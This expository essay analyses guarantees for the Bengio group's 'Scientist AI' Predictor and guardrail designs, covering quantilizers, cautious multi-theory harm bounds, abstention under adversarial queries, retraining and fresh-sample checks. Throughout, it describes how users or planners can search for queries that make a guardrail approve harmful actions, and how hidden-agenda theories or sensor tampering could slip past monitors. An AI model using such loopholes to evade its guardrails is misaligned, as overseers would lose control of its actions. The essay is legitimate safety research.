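The critic in the online discussion also argued that the equivalent of persistent goals can arise wherever a system's world model doesn't match reality. This would require no hidden goal and, according to the critic, no inaccurate predictions.

Suppose wide roads have fewer crashes because cities tend to build them in quiet areas. A world model might correctly predict the number of crashes on every existing road but wrongly attribute the wide roads' safety to their width. If a city used this model every year to choose the safest construction plan, it would keep widening its roads. After 20 years, an outside observer might reasonably suspect that some part of the system had the goal of widening roads.

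If the planner's aim were to increase crashes, it would use the same model to make roads narrower, so the push towards wide roads comes from the planner's search combined with a mistake in the model. But the mistake could be in P_n itself, if the data don't show why wide roads are safer. In that case, bringing Q closer to P_n would not help stop the widening. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say their theorems don't settle whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards.

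The critic also expected a powerful predictor to form hypotheses about itself, whereas the 2025 plan was meant to prevent such situational awareness. The 2026 design partly reflects the critic's point, since the Predictor must forecast what will happen when people see its answers.

The plan's defender replied that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end, a system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent. At the other end is a system whose training signal depends only on its answers and not on what they cause. An agent could still emerge by accident, but the defender thought this much less likely. The critic agreed that the proposals probably do reduce agency, but expected the safeguards to fail once systems had superhuman abilities.

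Neither of them put a number on the remaining risk. Fornasiere and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They hope to limit the last two while increasing intelligence. This view is easier to defend than the claim that a unique answer leaves no room for goals, but it requires measuring how goal-directed a Predictor is, which the average loss doesn't do.

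### Agents inside the exact posterior

A separate worry is that P_n could give weight to theories that contain agents with hidden agendas. Bengio and colleagues credit it to a 2016 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Their first answer is that an agenda makes a theory longer, and 10 extra bits reduce a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024.

If that theory and the shorter version without the agenda are the only candidates and fit the data equally well, the theory with the agenda has a posterior weight of about 0.001. It can then change any answer by at most 0.1 percentage points, because P_n is a weighted average. But the shortest theory that fits the data might itself contain agents, and then the prior would favour that theory.

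Their second answer is that planning a takeover uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This may make such theories less likely in Q, but it doesn't affect P_n, which by definition has no shortage of computation.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being a malicious agent itself. If such a theory gained a lot of weight, they expect the agent to show up in the system's explanations. The theory would also predict the harm the agent causes, which would make the guardrail more cautious. But a theory could instead fit all the past data and then predict "no harm" at a critical moment, which would make the guardrail less cautious. If that theory had a large weight in P_n, a perfectly trained Predictor would repeat its forecast and still have zero loss.

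## Guarantees that hold when the user searches

An average-case bound no longer protects a user who can ask any question and act on any answer. Developers can respond by limiting the search, treating the answers more cautiously, or letting the system refuse to answer. They can also retrain it on the questions that users choose, or recheck the answer a user is about to act on.

### Limiting how far the planner searches

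Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a "quantilizer". It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best-looking action. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-looking 1%.

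According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of relying on this quantilizer is at most 100 times that of drawing an action directly from the trusted distribution. Sampling from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost rises by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 100 when q is 0.01.

The same limit applies to the Predictor's errors. If the average error over the trusted actions is 10^(−6), the expected error on this quantilizer's action is at most 10^(−4), however the errors are distributed among the actions. A planner that takes the best of 100 random draws has the same limit, but its action ranks lower on average, about 1% from the top compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer.

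This guarantee limits the planner to actions that are already fairly common in the trusted distribution. If a brilliant plan comes up once in a million trusted actions, the planner would need a q of about one in a million to pick it reliably, and the bound on its expected error would then be 1. A safe q must be well above the total weight of the queries that the Predictor gets badly wrong.

Developers often limit or penalize the planner's divergence from the trusted distribution instead of fixing q. The choice of divergence matters a great deal. In the table below, bad queries have total probability 10^(−5) under the trusted distribution. Each limit is just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with the stated q. Each entry is the largest possible chance that a planner within the limit acts on a bad query.

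| What the developers limit | Limit permits q = 0.37 | Limit permits q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a planner can make a few bad queries 12,000 times as likely and still stay within the first column's limit of 1 nat.

A planner does better than this worst case if it exactly maximizes the expected answer minus β times the KL divergence from the trusted distribution π. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to π(a) × e^(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the answer for action a. The answers lie between 0 and 1, so the density ratio can't exceed e^(1/β), which is 100 when β is about 0.22. This bound weakens or disappears if the planner scores actions on a wider scale, such as log-odds.

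The guarantee also disappears if the planner subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and always takes the action with the best resulting score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the losses of such a planner can be unlimited when it chooses from a continuum of actions, because the planner puts all its probability on one action, which may have almost none under the trusted distribution.

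Carey also examines what the score leaves out. Suppose the unmeasured part of an action's value is never positive and lowers value by k on average under the trusted distribution. A q-quantilizer then loses at most k/q on average, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. But if the unmeasured part can be positive and arbitrarily large, a quantilizer has no guarantee. For example, one trusted action in a thousand might prevent a disaster that the score doesn't measure, and a quantilizer might never pick that action.

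This exception doesn't matter for the gap between Q and P_n, because developers can count only the overestimates, which are never negative. It does matter if the planner asks about the wrong goal.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one of them, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the recorded games only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the theorem applied. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games, and the networks only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

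Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. With q = 0.1, ten choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely. That matters little if each action does a small, separate harm, but a harm that needs ten specific steps could become far more likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Quantilizing can protect a planner from the effects of its own search, but it can't protect a guardrail from attackers, because they have no reason to limit their search. The chemical customer who adds a seven after every refusal, for example, won't agree to submit a random order from his top 1%.

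### Trusting the most cautious plausible answer

A planner can instead search freely but rank actions by a lower limit on their value. Suppose L(a) is at most P_n(a) for every action a. Let c be the action with the highest lower limit and b the action that is best under P_n. Then

P_n(c) ≥ L(c) ≥ L(b) = P_n(b) − [P_n(b) − L(b)]

The planner loses at most the term in brackets, the uncertainty about the best action. Large uncertainty about the other actions doesn't add to this loss, because it can't make them look more valuable. This approach, called pessimism, underlies many methods for training agents from fixed recordings. However, the planner will miss good actions whose value is very uncertain.

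The lower limits have to hold for all the actions at once. If each has a 99% chance of being valid, about 100 of the planner's ten thousand limits will be too high, and the planner is most likely to choose the actions with those limits. If the errors are normal, a modest change fixes this. Setting each limit 4.8 standard deviations below the estimate, instead of 2.3, makes all ten thousand valid with 99% confidence. A user who can search 10^100 queries would need about 21.5 standard deviations, and the normal distribution shouldn't be trusted that far into the tail. For a neural network, the standard deviations would also be learned estimates, and a search could exploit their errors.

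In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a cautious limit on the risk of harm from the posterior over theories of the world. They assume that one of the theories is correct, but that we don't know which. Averaging the theories' forecasts may hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. The highest forecast of harm is at least as high as the correct theory's, so a guardrail that uses it is safe. The guardrail also has to exclude theories that fit the data badly, because otherwise some far-fetched theory would block every action.

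The guardrail ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps.

Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior as a share of the running total |
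|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Second | 9% | 2% | 0.09 |
| Third | 1% | 60% | 0.01 |

The posterior predictive chance of harm is about 0.9%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would approve the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail keeps the first two theories, estimates a 2% chance of harm and blocks the action. With α = 0.005 it also keeps the third, and its estimate rises to 60%.

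If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least the true theory's chance of harm at all times and for every action and context simultaneously. The guarantee therefore holds however long the user searches.

Bengio and colleagues begin the proof by showing that the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not increase on average as data arrive. They compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by holding the share until it did. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. Posteriors add up to at most one, so the true theory then always meets the condition for staying on the list.

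The cautious limit holds with high probability in the user's actual world, whereas the exact posterior's immunity to the optimizer's curse holds on average over all the worlds the prior allows. The cautious limit assumes that the system's countable set of theories includes the true one and gives it a positive prior, so Demski's objection to assuming that one of the theories is true applies in full.

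Even if the set contains the true theory, α may have to be tiny. If the true theory takes 20 bits to write down, its prior is about one in a million, and a 99% guarantee requires α below 10^(−8). If the leading theory has half the posterior, the list could then contain up to about 70 million theories. A realistic theory would be much longer than 20 bits. Nobody knows the true theory's prior in advance, so nobody can check that α is small enough.

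Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for data drawn independently from one distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the theory the guardrail picks must predict at least as much harm as the true one, so the guardrail never underestimates the harm in any context. The theorem guarantees that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior, but it gives no bound on how long that takes.

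### How the cautious limit performs

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features raise the average payout. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so seeking high payouts makes an explosion more likely. The agent initially treats all 1,024 possible rules as equally likely, and there are few enough that it can calculate the posterior exactly. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the results cover 10,000 games.

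With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail rejected nearly every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. With α close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At moderate values, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that uses the posterior predictive, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

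The estimates were too low less often than the theorem allows, particularly at high α. But at high α, they were usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the most important failures.

Even a guardrail that uses the true theory can allow many accidents, because its cautious limit applies to one action at a time. If the agent takes an approved action with a 10% chance of harm on each of 25 turns, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. Developers therefore still need to control the total risk.

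It doesn't stop an asker with private information either, such as the engineer who knows which bridge is cracked.

The cautious limit may still help against data tampering. Suppose a sensor reports harm, and one theory predicts actual harm while another predicts only what the sensor will record. Both fit the data equally well until somebody disables the sensor. Bengio and colleagues show that a sufficiently small α is likely to keep both theories on the list until then. If disabling the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

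### When the cautious limit is only approximate

The 2024 paper lists approximation error as an open problem and raises the question of how developers could ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Such loopholes could be in the list of theories or in the chance of harm under each theory.

The list of theories doesn't depend on the query, so a user's search can't change it, and developers could spend months improving it. But if it leaves out the true theory, the user can look for an action that only the true theory predicts will be harmful. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this list is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A theory that training rarely produces may have no visible effect on an average but could give the highest forecast of harm.

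The chance of harm under a theory does depend on the query, and for a realistic theory a network would have to estimate it. Let h(x) be the chance of harm under the true theory for query x, and e(x) the network's error in estimating it. If the true theory is on the list, then

highest estimate of harm ≥ h(x) − e(x)

Errors about the other theories can make the guardrail too cautious but not too lax. To get a harmful action approved, a user needs a query for which the network underestimates the harm under the true theory and also predicts little harm under every other theory on the list. Such a query should be harder to find than one that only has to make a single estimate too low, but it may not be much harder if one network makes all the estimates, since the same error could lower them all.

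The remaining errors also make the guardrail more cautious, because it takes the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose 10,000 theories all give an action the same chance of harm, and the network's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The guardrail will overestimate the chance of harm by about 1.9 percentage points. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here it makes the guardrail block harmless actions.

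### Declining to answer

A system can avoid some wrong answers by refusing to answer some questions. Under the strictest rule, it answers only if every function that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the correct function is one of them, the answer can't be wrong, whatever question a user finds. Kalai and Kanade point out that a system following this rule may refuse every question, even when all the questions come from the training distribution.

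Suppose developers know that at most one possible action is harmful, and that the thousand actions they have tested are safe. Any untested action could be the harmful one, so the strict rule approves none of them. A system that calls every action safe would make at most one mistake and have a very good average record, but an adversary who found the harmful action could get it approved.

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm is a compromise between these extremes. It receives n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled questions. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount r for a refusal. The algorithm first fits a function to the training examples. It then chooses which questions to refuse so that the average penalty over the batch is as low as possible in the worst case, where the true function could be any function in a known class that also fits the examples.

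They prove a guarantee against an adversary who sees the training data and replaces m of the questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost is at most

r × m/n + [2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]/n

for every set of replacements simultaneously. The number d is the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of questions that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If n is 100,000, d is 10, r is 0.05 and the adversary replaces a tenth of the questions, the average cost is at most about 0.009 with 99% confidence. If the adversary replaces all of them, the limit is about 0.054.

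The system does almost as well as one that knows which questions the adversary replaced and refuses exactly those. Kalai and Kanade credit Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) with the first guarantee of this kind for every class with a finite VC dimension. Goldwasser et al. also proved that such an algorithm needs to see the unlabelled questions. Ignoring logarithms, the second term in their guarantee shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) instead of d/n, which in this example means 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

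These limits are still averages over a batch. With 100,000 questions, the second term alone allows about 360 wrong answers, and a user who compares all the answers may act on one of them. Developers could avoid this by filling the batch with copies of the query that the user wants to act on, so that Kalai and Kanade's limit applies to that query alone. But the algorithm would then become the strict rule, because a single function that disagrees would make it refuse every copy. In the example with at most one harmful action, it would refuse to approve any untested action.

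The Predictor doesn't meet the other conditions of the theorem either. The developers would need exact labels and a class of manageable size that contains the correct function. For the Predictor, exact labels are values of P_n, which nobody can calculate. For numerical answers, Kalai and Kanade have an efficient algorithm only for linear functions. They also report that earlier systems with stricter guarantees couldn't learn some very simple classes, such as functions that test whether a point lies inside a rectangle.

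Refusing also has to be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume in the 2026 paper that nothing happens if the Scaffold withholds an answer, and say that other cases need separate analysis. If a guardrail refuses to approve an emergency change to a patient's ventilator, doing nothing may be the most dangerous option. Bengio and colleagues say that developers need to give agents a conservative fallback action.

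### Retraining on the queries users choose

If a planner keeps finding the Predictor's mistakes, developers can add the planner's queries to the training set. Suppose the planner's latest queries make up half of the new training distribution, and developers reduce the average error to ε again. The expected error on those queries is then at most 2ε, since their density ratio is at most 2. But the planner will then search the new network, as adversaries did each time KataGo was repaired.

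A limit on the total number of mistakes can hold even when the user searches for them. Suppose one of a million candidate rules answers every yes-or-no query correctly. The system always follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far, and it learns the right answer after each query. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the system makes at most 19 mistakes, however the user chooses the queries. By the same argument, the limit for a network with 2^16,000,000 possible settings would be 16 million mistakes, provided one of the settings answers every query correctly.

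Paul Christiano has argued that average performance and continued retraining are enough when decisions are "low-stakes", meaning that no small number of them matters much and developers can retrain the system before its errors add up to a disaster. If each of the 19 mistakes costs $10,000, the total over a million decisions is $190,000, or 19 cents per decision. But a single mistake that releases a dangerous pathogen is a disaster however few other mistakes the system makes.

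For harms that require many errors, this argument could work well alongside the 2026 safety theorem. In the mental-health chatbot example, serious harm to 100 users requires 10,000 wrong approvals. If the developers detect the problem after the first hundred wrong approvals, they can retrain the guardrail or switch it off. This depends on detecting the problem, and gradual manipulation is hard to see in a single conversation.

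The system also has to learn the right answers. An accident after an approval doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, because an action with a 1% chance of harm will sometimes cause harm. If the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out what would have happened. Retraining can therefore correct some wrong approvals, but there is little information for correcting wrong refusals.

### Whether retraining rewards consequences

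The 2026 design forbids developers from rewarding or selecting a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Retraining it on a planner's queries may break this rule, depending largely on how developers obtain the queries.

Choosing the queries changes their weights but not the correct answers. The loss on each query still measures the distance from P_n, so a Predictor can't lower its loss by helping the planner. But an imperfect Predictor's errors tend to be on queries with small weights, so whoever sets the weights influences which errors remain.

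Suppose a lottery next year will give a mining site to company A or company B. A planner working for A asks almost only about futures in which A wins. If developers retrain the Predictor on these queries, it will become more accurate about A's plans and may stay wrong about B's. The pattern of errors then depends on the planner's goal, even though nobody has rewarded an outcome.

Bengio and colleagues rule this out formally by requiring the training-query distribution to give a query the same weight as its counterpart with future random events relabelled. If the two lottery results are otherwise interchangeable, queries about A winning need the same total weight as the matching queries about B. The developers could meet this requirement by adding the B version of every query about A. The number of versions doubles with each future random event, so with many events the developers would have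 to sample from the versions.

It would be simpler to search for errors without regard to the outcomes they favour. For example, a program could look for queries where the Predictor's answers contradict one another. If someone swapped the lottery results throughout, the program would find the swapped versions of the same queries, so the training process would still treat both companies alike. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues note that their training methods let developers concentrate on cases where the approximation is poor. But a search for contradictions won't find every error, because a Predictor's wrong answers can agree with one another.

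Results from real use are harder to fit into the design. The 2026 rules let developers record them as ordinary observations and include them in a larger dataset for a later training run. That run targets a new posterior, and its loss doesn't reward good outcomes. But if developers withdraw each Predictor that causes an accident and keep the first one that seems harmless, they are selecting Predictors by their consequences. This could favour a Predictor whose harms are hard to notice.

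The developers could avoid much of this selection by retraining on a fixed schedule. But a fixed schedule conflicts with Christiano's argument, which relies on responding quickly to errors, and few developers would leave a harmful system running until the next scheduled date.

### Checking the selected query

A planner that has compared ten thousand actions needs an accurate answer only for the one it is about to take. Extra computation on that one query can be very effective. Suppose the system draws m fresh theories from the exact posterior and averages their predictions for the chosen action. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

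√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With 10,000 theories, the answer is within 1.6 percentage points of P_n with 99% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on how many actions the planner compared, because the system draws these theories after the planner has chosen.

The planner may try another action if the first one fails the check. The developers can cover k checks by replacing δ with δ/k. With 99% confidence, the answers to 10,000 checks all have errors of at most 2.7 percentage points. Making 10^100 checks would raise this limit only to about 11 points. Fresh sampling therefore limits error under search much more reliably than a fixed set of errors that the user can explore.

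This requires sampling noise that the user can't predict or reproduce. In the 2025 plan, identical queries always get the same answer. If developers did this by reusing the same random numbers, a user with a copy of the system could search for queries where those numbers happen to give a favourable answer. The final check should use secret random numbers, so that the user can't run it in private.

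The theories also have to come from the exact posterior, which is the condition the Scientist AI can't meet. If its generator never produces the theory that predicts harm from a certain action, drawing 10,000 theories instead of 100 only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

Besides sampling repeatedly and generating explanations to improve its first answer, the system Bengio and colleagues propose could respond to a suspected attack by creating artificial examples related to the query and immediately revising its probability estimate. They compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacks against it, but here the revision happens while the system is in use. This method needs no real-world results, so it also avoids the conflict over rewarding consequences.

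A separate checker can make an attack much harder. Suppose the Predictor and the checker each have bad queries with a total weight of 10^(−5). If the errors are independent, only one random query in 10^10 is bad for both. But if they make the same mistakes, the checker adds no protection. An adversary can also search for queries that both get wrong, since together they form a single larger system that either approves a proposal or doesn't.

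The search for explanations also acts as an optimizing user. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generator to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the answer. An explanation can do that because it is correct, or because the Predictor is overconfident about one of its steps. Suppose a proposed drug has an obscure danger. The generator might find an argument for its safety that includes one false statement to which the Predictor assigns 99% probability. The argument would greatly reduce the uncertainty, so the search would select it over a correct explanation that left the question open.
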